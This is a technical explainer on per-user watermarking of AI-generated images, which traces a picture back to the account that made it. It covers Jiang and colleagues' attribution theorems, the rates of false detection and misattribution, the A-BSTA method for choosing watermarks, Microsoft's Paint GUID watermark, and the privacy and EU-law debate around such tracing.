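# Per-User Watermarks for Tracing AI-Generated Content to the User Who Made It

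## How a per-user watermark works and where it is used

A per-user watermark is a hidden string of bits that a generative AI service embeds in everything a registered user makes with it. Each user gets a different string. If a picture later turns up in a fraud or a propaganda campaign, the service can extract the string, compare it with the strings assigned to its users, and identify the account with the closest match.

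Most watermarking of AI output uses one watermark for everything a service generates. The service can then check whether a given picture came from it, which is called detection. Attribution also identifies the user who generated the picture. A shared watermark cannot support attribution because every user's output carries the same bits. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, the central work on the subject, argue for attribution as a response to misuse, because when someone posts a political deepfake anonymously, knowing that an AI made it does not help the service suspend the account or the police find the person.

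### Encoder, decoder and bitwise accuracy

A per-user watermark uses two programs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a piece of content and a bitstring and returns content that looks the same to a person but carries the bits. The decoder takes any content and returns a bitstring. Jiang and colleagues used three existing image methods: HiDDeN, StegaStamp, and PRC. HiDDeN and StegaStamp use neural networks to add the bits to a finished image, while PRC puts them into the random noise from which an image generator starts. Any method will work if its watermark holds many bits. The original version of Tree-Ring cannot tell users apart because it hides one fixed pattern.

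The decoder makes mistakes, especially after somebody has compressed or blurred the picture. It also returns a bitstring for every input, including a photograph that no encoder ever touched. So the service cannot simply look a decoded string up in a table. It has to ask how close the string is to each user's, and the measure of closeness is bitwise accuracy, the fraction of positions in which two strings of length n agree:

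BA(w, w′) = (number of positions where w and w′ agree) / n

For example, a service might give each of its three users an 8-bit watermark. Ana, one of the users, generates a picture and posts it. The hosting site compresses the picture, and the decoder reads 10110110 from the compressed copy.

| User | Watermark | Agreement with 10110110 | Bitwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10110010 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
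| Ben | 00101110 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Chloe | 11000101 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |

Suppose the service counts content as its own only if the bitwise accuracy is at least 0.75. Ana's string meets that threshold, so the service detects the picture. Her string is also the best match, so the service attributes the picture to her despite the misread bit.

If the decoder is given an ordinary holiday photo, it might by chance return 01101110, which matches Ben's watermark in 7 of 8 positions. The service would then declare the photo AI-generated and name Ben, who had nothing to do with it. Such accidents are common with strings this short. Eight random bits match any given string in six or more positions about one time in seven. By default, Jiang and colleagues use 64 bits and a threshold of 0.9, so at least 58 positions must match. This makes chance matches far rarer, and the next section calculates how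 rare.

### The three phases

When user i signs up, the provider chooses a string wᵢ as the user's watermark and stores it in a database next to the account. Two users with similar strings are easy to confuse, so a later section covers how to choose the strings.

In the generation phase, the user sends a prompt, the model produces the content, the encoder embeds wᵢ in it, and the service returns only the marked version.

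The last phase starts when someone brings the provider a piece of content C. The decoder reads a string D(C) from it, and the provider computes the bitwise accuracy between D(C) and the watermark of each of its s users. It then applies a rule for detection, where τ is the detection threshold, some number above one half:

detect C if maxⱼ BA(D(C), wⱼ) ≥ τ

If C passes, the provider attributes it to the user whose watermark gives that maximum:

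i* = the j for which BA(D(C), wⱼ) is largest

Detection differs slightly from detection with a shared watermark, because content counts as the service's own if it comes close to *any* of s strings. More strings raise the chance of catching real output, but also of flagging content the service didn't generate. In practice this downside looks small. Jiang and colleagues compared four shared watermarks, one at a time, with a set of 100,000 user watermarks, and the detection results were comparable.

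The provider does not have to search all its accounts. It may leave out users whom it has verified offline and trusts, or narrow the list using IP addresses and patterns of behaviour. Jiang and colleagues set aside the question of how to choose the candidates, but the choice matters because if the user who made the content is not on the list, the system will either return nothing or name the wrong person.

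Three rates measure how well all this works. The true detection rate of user i is the probability that the service detects content which that user generated:

TDRᵢ = Pr( maxⱼ BA(D(C), wⱼ) ≥ τ ), for C drawn from user i's output

The false detection rate is the same probability for content that no AI made:

FDR = Pr( maxⱼ BA(D(C), wⱼ) ≥ τ ), for C drawn from non-AI content

And the true attribution rate of user i is the probability that the service both detects the user's content and traces it to the right account:

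TARᵢ = Pr( maxⱼ BA(D(C), wⱼ) ≥ τ and BA(D(C), wᵢ) > BA(D(C), wⱼ) for every j ≠ i ), for C drawn from user i's output

TDR and TAR have a subscript because they vary by user. Users have different watermarks and request different kinds of images, some of which retain a watermark better than others. FDR has no subscript because non-AI content is not tied to any user.

TDRᵢ counts user i's picture as detected even when it matches only another user's watermark. The difference TDRᵢ − TARᵢ is therefore the share of user i's output that the service detects but doesn't attribute to them. Except in exact ties, the service attributes this content to the wrong person. False detections also lead to wrong attributions. The service automatically attributes any content that passes the threshold, so every false detection links a real customer to something they never generated, as happened to Ben.

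### How new the idea was

Zhengyuan Jiang, Moyang Guo, Yuepeng Hu and Neil Zhenqiang Gong of Duke University first posted the paper in April 2024, and Yupu Wang joined them for the January 2026 version. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, under the narrower title *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Images*. This title fits the main experiments better because they all use images.

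Both versions describe the work as the "first systematic study" of user-level attribution by watermark. That claim depends mostly on the word "systematic", because methods for tying an image to a user existed before 2024. Stable Signature, which Pierre Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023, fine-tunes the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it produces carries a chosen bitstring. In its design, a provider gives each user a copy with a different string and can then identify whose copy made a picture. WOUAF, also from 2023, alters a model's weights according to a fingerprint for each user, with the stated purpose of user attribution. Jiang and colleagues cite Stable Signature, but only as a way of embedding watermarks, and do not cite WOUAF.

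Earlier work largely took the users' strings as given and concentrated on getting them into the pixels. Jiang and colleagues asked how detection and attribution depend on the whole set of strings, proved bounds that hold for any such set, and used the bounds to develop a method for choosing each new user's string. They also tested at a scale closer to that of a real service, with 100,000 users as the default and a million in one experiment. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its own image watermark, gives some support to the view that such a study was missing. It notes that another multi-user simulation is described in little detail and seems to encode a plain integer for each user, with no redundancy. Jiang and colleagues' claim to the first *systematic* study is therefore defensible, though a claim to the first per-user watermark would be false.

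Stable Signature and WOUAF suit a company that distributes copies of a model, each with its own mark built in. Jiang and colleagues instead assume a cloud service that keeps the model private and marks the output before sending it to the customer, so adding a user requires one more database entry and no retraining.

### What companies have deployed

Jiang and colleagues list watermarks already in use at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Stable Diffusion, all of which are used to detect AI-generated content. Google's is the best documented. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced its public checker in November 2025. The checker shows whether Google's AI generated or edited an image, but not who requested it.

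Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-O, a variant of Google's system available to outside partners, can hold a 136-bit payload in a 512 by 512 pixel image. That allows about 10⁴¹ possible values, enough to give every user a unique number, but this capacity is not evidence that Google does so. Gowal and colleagues write in general terms that a payload can serve different models, users and deployment settings. The concrete use they describe is distinguishing between the companies that buy watermarking as a service. In discussing payloads and deployment, they do not state that Google writes an individual account holder's identity into an image.

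SynthID-Image uses one signal to detect whether an image carries a watermark and decodes the payload separately, when someone needs it, whereas the Duke scheme uses the same bits for both. Gowal and colleagues point out that when the payload is just a user number, the decoder must get the entire number right, since one wrong bit points to another user. The Duke scheme tolerates some wrong bits because it looks for the nearest string in the database.

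There is direct evidence that Microsoft embeds an identifier in the pixels of generated images. In August 2026, the software developer Xusheng Li took apart the Windows programs Paint and Photos and traced how they generate images, in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*. Even on machines that run the image model locally, the program first sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the moderated prompt and a GUID, a 16-byte number meant to be unique. After the local model generates the image, a component called Watermarker.dll places the GUID between a fixed opening byte and a one-byte checksum, making 144 bits in all, and writes each bit into the image at least three times. The setting for the visible Copilot logo does not affect this process. If the embedding fails, Paint does not deliver the image. According to Tom's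 Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*, Photos logs an error and delivers the image anyway.

The same GUID appears in the file's C2PA metadata, a signed provenance record that many companies now attach to media. According to CyberInsider, that record lists the watermarking algorithm as a version of InvisMark, a method published by Microsoft researchers. *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) embedded 256 bits per image and proposed using them for a unique identifier plus error correction. The message in Paint is shorter, at 144 bits, so the published accuracy figures may not apply to it.

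### A fixed string or a fresh one

Press reports disagreed about what Microsoft's GUID identifies. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* calls it a tag "per image and per user", while CyberInsider describes it as unique to a single generation request, with nothing that persists from one image to the next. The mechanism Li traced supports CyberInsider's description. The server issues the GUID in response to a prompt, so two images made by one person should carry unrelated GUIDs.

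That makes it a different design from the one Jiang and colleagues study. With a fixed per-user string, the provider needs only a list of accounts and can trace a picture years later without having kept any record of its generation. The drawback is that all of a user's pictures share a mark, so anyone who has a decoder can group them as the work of one unnamed person, even without access to the provider's database. The shared mark also lets a provider combine evidence from several pictures. When Jiang and colleagues took a majority vote over several images known to come from the same user, the average TAR in one setting rose from 0.998 to 1.000.

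If each request gets a fresh identifier, an outsider can't use the identifiers to group images by user. Tracing an identifier to a person requires the provider's logs, so it is possible only while the provider keeps them. Those logs can reveal more than a per-user string would, since an entry can hold the prompt and the time as well as the account. Matching also changes, because the number of valid strings grows with each image rather than each customer. The attribution rates that Jiang and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence about Microsoft's system.

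Whether Microsoft can trace a GUID to a person depends on records that outsiders have not seen. Office Watch notes that Paint's image generator requires a Microsoft account, that each request includes the previous request's identifier (which links the prompts in a session), and that a Microsoft support page acknowledges collecting user and device identifiers with prompts to prevent abuse. Together, these make tracing feasible. No outsider has shown that Microsoft uses the watermark to trace users, and Office Watch reasonably complains that the company does not say how long it keeps the mapping between GUIDs and users or who may query it.

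### Privacy

Critics object to any such identifier because people have good reasons to publish without their names. Office Watch's examples are an AI-made image sent to a news tip line, one posted from a pseudonymous account, and a political poster that an agency might want to trace. The human rights group WITNESS has developed the argument furthest, for C2PA metadata. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells WITNESS's scenario, in which a documentary filmmaker sends a clip anonymously to a press freedom group, unaware that her editing software attaches her account details to every file she exports. WITNESS also worries that once content-marking systems are in place everywhere, governments could require marks to include an identity without needing new technology.

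A watermark in the pixels is better than metadata in that a stranger who opens the file cannot read a name from it. But it is harder for the user to find and remove. The filmmaker could have found the metadata panel and switched it off, but a user cannot inspect a hidden bitstring, and it may survive a screenshot, which does not carry over metadata.

Jiang and colleagues concede that attribution trades privacy for provenance. They reply that a provider can let only trusted parties, such as itself or a designated authority, verify whose watermark a picture carries. They compare this authority to the public key infrastructure, the system of certificate issuers that vouch for websites. The comparison is loose, because anyone can check a website's certificate, while this design prevents most people from checking a watermark. A bigger problem is that the restriction only addresses exposure to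 strangers, and critics are at least as worried about the trusted parties. The provider holds the database, picks the candidates and sets the threshold, and Jiang and colleagues name law enforcement among the intended beneficiaries. Restricting access also leaves the person identified with no independent way to contest the match. Nothing in the scheme limits what the provider may look up, so any limit has to come from company policy or law.

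### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". It has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page. The provision concerns the content's artificial origin and does not mention the user.

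The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) describe the aim as letting people tell AI content from other content and "verify its origin". In the more detailed documents, "origin" does not extend to the person who wrote the prompt, though the word alone could. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, providers should generally mark content with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and providers may add other fields. The law firm PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) lists these optional fields as the AI system, its provider, the time, the model version and the type of operation, with no user identifier.

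For metadata, at least, the Code encourages the richer record only "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", however. Where such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, data protection law applies. In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026) had argued against leaving the matter to data protection law, because what counts as personal data in signed metadata is contested and companies would decide differently.

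A provider can thus meet Article 50(2) with one watermark shared by all its users. Li drew the same conclusion about Paint, writing in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware that the Act requires a machine-readable mark "but not a prompt-specific GUID". Article 50(2) does not forbid a provider from adding such a GUID. It also does not require content to be traceable to a user, although Jiang and colleagues give "emerging regulatory requirements on content traceability" as one reason for user-level attribution.

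## What the theorems guarantee

Jiang and colleagues proved four theorems that give lower bounds on TDR and TAR and an upper bound on FDR. A provider can use these bounds to estimate how the scheme would behave with far more users than anyone could test. The proofs depend on two assumptions about the decoder, one for watermarked content and one for unwatermarked content.

### β-accurate and γ-random decoders

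A watermarking method is β-accurate if the decoder reads each bit of an embedded watermark correctly with probability β, independently of the other bits. The number of correct bits then follows a binomial distribution. At β = 0.99, the decoder misreads an average of 0.64 bits of a 64-bit watermark, and at β = 0.95 it misreads 3.2. The decoder reads some users' watermarks more accurately than others, so the theorems use a separate βᵢ for each user i. Editing an image lowers β, and the same formulas apply with the lower value.

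A method is γ-random if, on content without a watermark, each decoded bit is 1 with a probability between 0.5 − γ and 0.5 + γ, again independently of the others. If γ = 0, each decoded bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If γ = 0.05, each decoded bit matches the corresponding bit of a user's watermark with a probability of at most 0.55, whether that bit is 0 or 1.

### Detecting and attributing a user's content

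Write nᵢ for the number of positions in which the decoded string matches user i's watermark. Theorem 1 bounds the true detection rate:

TDRᵢ ≥ Pr(nᵢ ≥ τn) + Pr(nᵢ ≤ n − τn − α̲ᵢn)

Here α̲ᵢ is the lowest bitwise accuracy between user i's watermark and anyone else's. The term Pr(nᵢ ≥ τn) covers the ordinary case, in which the decoded string is close enough to the right watermark. The other term covers the case in which the decoder gets nearly every bit wrong. The decoded string is then close to the exact opposite of user i's watermark, and if another user's watermark is also near that opposite, the service detects the content but attributes it to the wrong user. This term rarely matters, and at τ = 0.9 it is exactly zero as long as every other user's watermark matches more than a tenth of user i's bits.

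Attribution is harder, because the right user also has to beat everyone else. Theorem 4 uses the closest-user overlap ᾱᵢ, the highest bitwise accuracy between user i's watermark and any other user's:

TARᵢ ≥ Pr(nᵢ ≥ max(⌊n(1 + ᾱᵢ)/2⌋ + 1, τn))

The half-brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The distance between two strings here is the number of positions in which they differ. Suppose user i's watermark is at distance d from user j's, and the decoder makes e errors on a picture by user i. The decoded string is then at distance e from user i's watermark and at least d − e from user j's. User i is therefore the closer match whenever e is smaller than d − e, or equivalently, smaller than d/2.

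The content is attributed to the correct user if the decoder makes fewer errors than half the distance between that user's watermark and the nearest other watermark. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. The theorem is conservative because it assumes that every error brings the decoded watermark closer to another user's watermark, but only errors in positions where the two users' watermarks differ do this.

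When τ is greater than (1 + ᾱᵢ)/2, any string close enough to user i's watermark to pass the detection threshold is also closer to it than to any other user's watermark. Jiang and colleagues summarise this as "detection implies attribution". Attribution to user i always requires nᵢ ≥ τn, and under this condition on τ, nᵢ ≥ τn is also enough. TARᵢ is therefore exactly Pr(nᵢ ≥ τn), as long as the decoder is β-accurate. This is a stronger result than the one Jiang and colleagues give. They argue that TDR and TAR must be nearly equal because their lower bounds are, which does not quite follow, since a rate can lie well above its lower bound.

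### A worked example with 64 bits

At the default settings, detection requires 58 of the 64 bits to match, so it tolerates up to 6 errors. When Jiang and colleagues chose 100,000 watermarks with A-BSTA, their selection algorithm, the two most similar watermarks matched in 47 of 64 bits (0.734). Since those two differ in 17 bits, the right user's watermark is still the closest match after 8 errors, but detection already fails at the seventh.

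TAR then depends only on how often the decoder makes 6 errors or fewer. The paper does not include this case, but its formula gives a TAR of 99.9996% at β = 0.99, 96% at β = 0.95 and 54% at β = 0.90. Once the average number of errors per image approaches 6, a few more errors lower TAR sharply.

The condition under which detection implies attribution holds until another user's watermark shares 52 bits with the true user's. Beyond that, the number of errors at which correct attribution is still guaranteed depends on the nearest other watermark. If that watermark shared 56 bits, it would differ in only 8 positions, and Theorem 4 would guarantee correct attribution only up to 3 errors. At β = 0.95, the TAR bound would fall to 60%.

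At 47 shared bits, almost every failure is a missed detection, in which the service names nobody. The service would blame a user who shares 47 bits with the true author only if the decoder misread at least 11 of the 17 positions where their watermarks differ. Even if all 99,999 other users were that close, the chance of blaming any of them at β = 0.95 would be below one in a million, again by a calculation that is not in the paper. In earlier experiments, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023, *The Stable Signature*) generated 100,000 images from 1,000 differently marked models and never identified the wrong user. They attributed this to a threshold high enough to keep ordinary images from passing as watermarked.

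### False accusations from ordinary content

Innocent users are at greater risk from content the service did not generate, because the FDR is also the rate at which ordinary photographs are wrongly attributed to a user.

Theorem 2 bounds the FDR by starting from the first user, whose watermark the provider draws uniformly at random:

FDR ≤ Pr(n₁ ≥ τn) + Pr(n₁ ≤ n − τn + ᾱ₁n)

A random watermark matches any decoded bit with probability one half, so n₁ behaves like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. The proof again uses the triangle inequality, here to show that a string that triggers a false detection either matches the first user's watermark or lies far enough from it to match someone else's. The bound is valid but has no practical value in the default case because, with an overlap of 47 bits, its last term is the probability that 64 fair tosses give 53 heads or fewer, which is nearly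 1.

Theorem 3 is the useful one:

FDR ≤ 1 − Pr(n′ < τn)ˢ

Here n′ follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability 0.5 + γ. The chance that a given user is not falsely matched is Pr(n′ < τn), and the theorem raises this to the power s to get the chance that none of the s users is. Fernandez and colleagues had already used this formula for fair bits, noting that the false-positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. Theorem 3 extends the formula to allow for bias.

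Jiang and colleagues applied their theorems to a service with 100 million users, assuming β = 0.99, γ = 0.05 and ᾱ = 0.8. The bounds came to 99.99% for both TDR and TAR, and 6% for FDR. The 6% is easy to reproduce. If each bit matches with probability 0.55, the chance of 58 or more matches out of 64 is about 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for any one user. Over 100 million users:

1 − (1 − 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰)^100,000,000 ≈ 0.06

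With a single shared watermark, the bound would be 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Telling users apart raised the FDR negligibly in the experiments with 100,000 users, but the increase may not be negligible with 100 million. The 6% figure is an upper bound under pessimistic assumptions. Nobody has measured the FDR with 100 million users, and it could be far lower. If it were 6%, a provider that checked a million ordinary photographs would wrongly name a customer for 60,000 of them.

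A provider can lower the bound by requiring more matching bits. The table extends the paper's calculation to stricter thresholds, still with 100 million users, γ = 0.05 and ᾱ = 0.8.

| Matches required | Errors tolerated | FDR bound | TAR bound at β = 0.99 | TAR bound at β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 6 | 6.0% | 99.9996% | 96% |
| 59 | 5 | 0.75% | 99.995% | 90% |
| 60 | 4 | 0.075% | 99.95% | 78% |

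Requiring two more bits to match cuts the FDR bound by a factor of about 80. For images that the decoder reads well, the bound on missed or misattributed images barely rises, but at β = 0.95 it rises from 4% to 22%. A large service would have good reason to accept that increase, because a wrong accusation can harm a person.

Checking fewer users also lowers the FDR bound. With 1,000 candidates and the original threshold of 58, it is about 6 in 10 million. This works only if the provider chooses the candidates using evidence other than the watermark match. If it checks everyone and then takes the 1,000 best matches as the candidates, the bound is the same as for checking everyone.

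### Are the users independent?

Theorem 3 multiplies probabilities across users, which is valid only if a match with one user doesn't change the probability of a match with another. This holds if the provider draws every watermark independently and uniformly at random. A-BSTA instead chooses each new watermark to be far from the existing ones.

The repair is simple and costs little. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. This rule, the union bound, gives

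FDR ≤ s × Pr(n′ ≥ τn)

For 100 million users, the result is 6.19%, compared with 6.00% from Theorem 3. This calculation, which is not in the paper, applies to A-BSTA's watermarks and to any other set of watermarks, as long as whoever chose the set had not seen the image.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, used the same rule in a benchmark of watermarks that point to provenance records. They set thresholds so that the probability of unmarked content matching a given registered key was at most one in a million. The bound on the probability of matching at least one of N keys is N times that, capped at 1. With 100 million keys, the bound is 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

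### Are the bits independent?

The union bound does not help if the decoded bits are biased or correlated, because Pr(n′ ≥ τn) still comes from a binomial distribution, which assumes they are neither. Real decoders often produce such bits. When Jiang and colleagues decoded 1,000 unwatermarked images, some positions were more biased towards 0 or 1 than others. Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder's raw output on ordinary images was correlated and highly biased. They corrected it by whitening, a transformation that removes the average bias and the correlations between positions.

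Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025). They ran three published decoders, including the uncorrected one from Stable Signature, on a million unwatermarked images each, and found bias, correlation or both in all three. They scored matches by the angle between vectors instead of by counting bits, but the theoretical false-alarm rate depends on a similar assumption. With randomly chosen reference strings, the measured rate agreed with theory. When they instead picked the reference string that lined up best with the decoder's bias, the rate was about 1 in 100 instead of the theoretical 1 in a million.

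Audio decoders can have the same fault. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a test of WavMark, a speech watermark, on 10,000 genuine recordings. The decoder was heavily biased towards 0, so the theoretical guarantee failed for an all-zero message.

In a per-user scheme, false accusations may therefore fall very unevenly. A customer whose watermark resembles what the decoder tends to return for ordinary photographs could be named repeatedly, while most customers never are. An average FDR would not show this. For example, *LaWa* (2024) reports a measured false-positive rate below the theoretical one at high thresholds, but that rate is an average over 100 random watermarks, too few to reveal much about the worst-affected of 100 million users. A provider could look for such users by decoding a large collection of ordinary images and replacing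 any watermark that comes up too often.

Random watermarks offer some protection without any assumption about the decoder. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a later benchmark that shares authors with the attribution paper, points out that if the provider picks a watermark at random, each decoded bit matches it with probability one half, even if the decoder returns the same string for every photograph. Combined with the union bound, this gives an FDR of at most 0.045% for 100 million random watermarks and 58 required matches, less than a hundredth of the attribution paper's figure. But this guarantee is an average over the provider's random draw. Once the watermarks are assigned, a customer whose watermark happens to resemble the decoder's output for ordinary photographs keeps a higher risk of false matches. Random watermarks also tend to lie closer together than A-BSTA's, which makes attribution less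 accurate.

*Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (Huang, Tian and Narayanan, 2026), which studies text, also places the randomness in a secret, here a key that the generator and decoder share. Its false-alarm limit α holds for any unwatermarked text, whatever its distribution. Detection still gets harder with more users. With T possible messages, the limit on missed detections depends on α/T, so each message gets a smaller share of the false-alarm allowance as T grows.

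Testing cannot confirm false-alarm rates as low as a large service needs. After whitening, the decoders that Gesny and colleagues studied matched theory down to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁶, the lowest that a million images could check. The calculation for 100 million users depends on a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than a thousand times smaller. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that bits decoded from unmarked images by one recent system, PixelSeal, closely followed the binomial distribution. They add that showing a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 by observation alone would take 3,688 independent sources with no false positives.

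### Theory compared with measurement

Jiang and colleagues compared their bounds with results from unedited images. They estimated each user's βᵢ from the average bitwise accuracy on test images, and γ from how often the decoder returned a 1 on non-AI images. The TDR and TAR bounds were close to the measured averages, while the FDR bound was well above the measured rate.

The paper attributes the loose bound on the false detection rate (FDR) to the bits being unevenly biased, whereas the theorem treats them all alike. The bound is also loose because Theorem 3 lets every bit lean towards every user's watermark at once. This is impossible, because a bit that leans towards 1 leans away from every user who has a 0 there. With 64 bits and 58 required matches, raising each bit's match probability from 0.50 to 0.55 multiplies the bound by 137. The measured FDR was nearly zero, but it came from only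 1,000 images. Even zero false detections in that sample would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%.

The estimate of γ may also be too low. If it pools all positions, opposite biases cancel out. For example, a decoder that always returned the same string, half ones and half zeros, would appear perfectly random by that measure.

The predicted and measured TAR also agree less closely than they appear to on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 0.99, the value assumed in the large-scale calculation, the formula predicts about 4 failures per million images. The measured average TAR for HiDDeN on Stable Diffusion images is 0.998, or about 2,000 failures per million. Errors concentrated in a few difficult images would produce this gap, because those images fail even when the average accuracy is high.

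For the least accurate users, the mismatch is reversed. Jiang and colleagues report an average βᵢ of 0.90 for the worst 1% of users at 64 bits. If errors were independent, that accuracy would give a TAR of about 54%, but every user in the main experiment had a measured TAR above 0.94. Either the two figures come from different conditions or the errors are far from independent. A provider that wants to know how reliably it can trace a particular user should therefore measure that user's TAR instead of calculating it from βᵢ.

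## How each user's watermark is chosen

By Theorem 4, the fewer bits a user's watermark shares with the nearest other one, the more decoding errors attribution can tolerate. Ideally, a provider would choose all its watermarks together and make the greatest overlap between any two as small as possible. It can't do this because it doesn't know how many people will sign up. Jiang and colleagues therefore choose one watermark at each registration. The first user gets a random string, and user s gets the string w that solves

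minimise maxᵢ BA(wᵢ, w), over the existing users i = 1, …, s − 1

The new watermark is thus the string whose greatest overlap with any existing watermark is smallest.

Even choosing the best available watermark for each new user would not produce the best overall set. Suppose watermarks have 3 bits and the first is 000. The best choice for the second user is 111, which shares no bits with it. Any third watermark must then share two bits with one of them. A provider that knew it would have three users could have chosen 000, 011 and 101, where each pair shares only one bit.

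### The farthest string problem

Jiang and colleagues point out that choosing the next watermark is the farthest string problem, which is to find a string as far as possible from every string in a given set. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They conclude that a provider needs an approximate method.

That conclusion is fair for finding the best addition to an arbitrary list of strings. But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and a provider builds its own list. NP-hardness also does not rule out approximate answers that are good enough in practice, or mean that building a well-separated set from scratch is hard.

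### A-BSTA step by step

A-BSTA adapts an exact algorithm, the bounded search tree algorithm (BSTA), which Jens Gramm and colleagues published in 2003. Both look for a string that shares at most m bits with every existing watermark. A-BSTA sets m to the greatest overlap of the previous user's watermark, allows itself 8 bit flips, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random string as the candidate.
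2. Find the existing watermark that shares the most bits with the candidate. If they share m bits or fewer, assign the candidate to the new user and stop.
3. If the overlap exceeds m by more than the number of flips left, abandon this branch, because the remaining flips cannot bring it down to m.
4. Otherwise, pick any m + 1 of the shared positions. Flip the candidate's bit at one of them and return to step 2 with one flip fewer. If that fails, undo the flip and try the next position.
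5. If every branch fails, raise m by one and start again from a new random string.

Step 4 uses m + 1 positions because a valid watermark can agree with the closest existing watermark in at most m positions. The two watermarks must therefore differ in at least one of the m + 1 positions, so at least one of the flips moves the candidate towards the valid watermark.

The exact algorithm starts from the opposite of the first user's watermark and allows m flips, which is enough to reach any solution. It took more than 8 hours to choose 16 watermarks. A-BSTA allows only 8 flips, so it is certain to find a solution only if one lies within 8 bits of its random start. It may therefore raise m even when a better string exists farther away.

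In the earlier example, Ana's 8-bit watermark is 10110010, Ben's is 00101110 and Chloe's is 11000101. Chloe's matches each of the others in 2 positions, so when Dan signs up, the search for his watermark starts at m = 2. It fails because no 8-bit string matches each of the three in at most 2 positions. In every position, at least one of the three watermarks has a 0 and at least one has a 1, so Dan's bit must match at least one of them. That makes at least 8 matches across three watermarks, so at least one watermark must match Dan's in 3 or more positions.

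The algorithm raises m to 3 and draws, say, 01011001.

| Candidate for Dan | Bits shared with Ana | Bits shared with Ben | Bits shared with Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01011001 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 00011001 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Chloe's watermark is the closest, with 4 shared bits. Flipping the second bit, one of those 4, gives a string that shares exactly 3 bits with everyone's watermark, so Dan gets 00011001.

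### Comparison with simpler methods

Jiang and colleagues compared A-BSTA with three alternatives. The first picks each watermark at random. The second computes it from the user's ID with a hash function, which turns its input into a random-looking string. The third, Non Redundant Guess (NRG), is an existing approximate algorithm for the farthest string problem. Like A-BSTA, it flips bits shared with the closest watermark, but it chooses those bits at random and never goes back to try other choices.

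| Method | Greatest overlap, 1,000 users | Greatest overlap, 100,000 users | Average time per watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.766 (49 bits) | 0.875 (56 bits) | 0.01 ms |
| Hash of user ID | 0.813 (52 bits) | 0.875 (56 bits) | not reported |
| NRG | not reported | 0.766 (49 bits) | 2.11 ms |
| A-BSTA | 0.672 (43 bits) | 0.734 (47 bits) | 24 ms |

Hashing behaves like random choice, as expected. Its worse result at 1,000 users looks like bad luck, since about one in nine random sets contains a pair of watermarks that close.

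A-BSTA's advantage comes from its random start. When it started from the opposite of the first user's watermark, as the exact algorithm does, its greatest overlap was 0.875, no better than random choice. This is because A-BSTA flips at most 8 bits, so all later watermarks from that start lie within 8 bits of the same string, and no two of them can differ in more than 16 positions. NRG can flip more bits and depends less on where it starts. A random start only reduced its greatest overlap from 0.766 to 0.750.

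### When the choice matters

At the default settings, a nearby watermark reduces the guarantee only if it shares more than 51 bits. The table shows how the guarantee changes above that threshold and how many of 100,000 users with random watermarks would be affected. The user counts are estimates from the binomial distribution and do not come from the paper.

| Bits shared with the nearest watermark | Errors tolerated | TAR bound at β = 0.95 | Users affected, out of 100,000 |
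|---|---|---|---|
| 51 or fewer | 6 | 96% | about 97,700 |
| 52 or 53 | 5 | 90% | about 2,200 |
| 54 or 55 | 4 | 78% | about 100 |
| 56 | 3 | 60% | about 3 |

So even choosing watermarks at random leaves the bound unchanged for almost every user. For the few exceptions, the actual TAR falls much less than this conservative bound does if errors are independent across the 64 positions, because few errors then land where the two watermarks differ. For a user whose neighbour shares 56 bits, the actual TAR at β = 0.95 falls by only about 0.02 percentage points.

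The same holds for much larger services. Suppose the decoder makes at most 6 errors on a picture, so the picture passes the threshold for the right user. The service can name someone else only if another user's watermark is also within 6 bits of the decoded string. If watermarks are random, the decoded string is no more related to the other users' watermarks than a string decoded from an ordinary photograph would be. The earlier bound on false detections therefore applies here too, and with 100 million users the chance of this is at most 0.045%. A threshold that keeps false detections rare also keeps this kind of confusion rare on average.

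Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report a benefit after mild JPEG compression. Among the 1,000 users with the lowest TARs under each method, A-BSTA did better than NRG, which did better than random choice. They attribute this to smaller overlaps between watermarks. Smaller overlaps cannot explain the gap between A-BSTA and NRG at the default threshold, because both methods keep every pair of watermarks below 52 shared bits, so detection already implies attribution. The decoder could instead be reading some strings more accurately than others, or the gap could be due to chance, since each user's rate is based on only 100 images.

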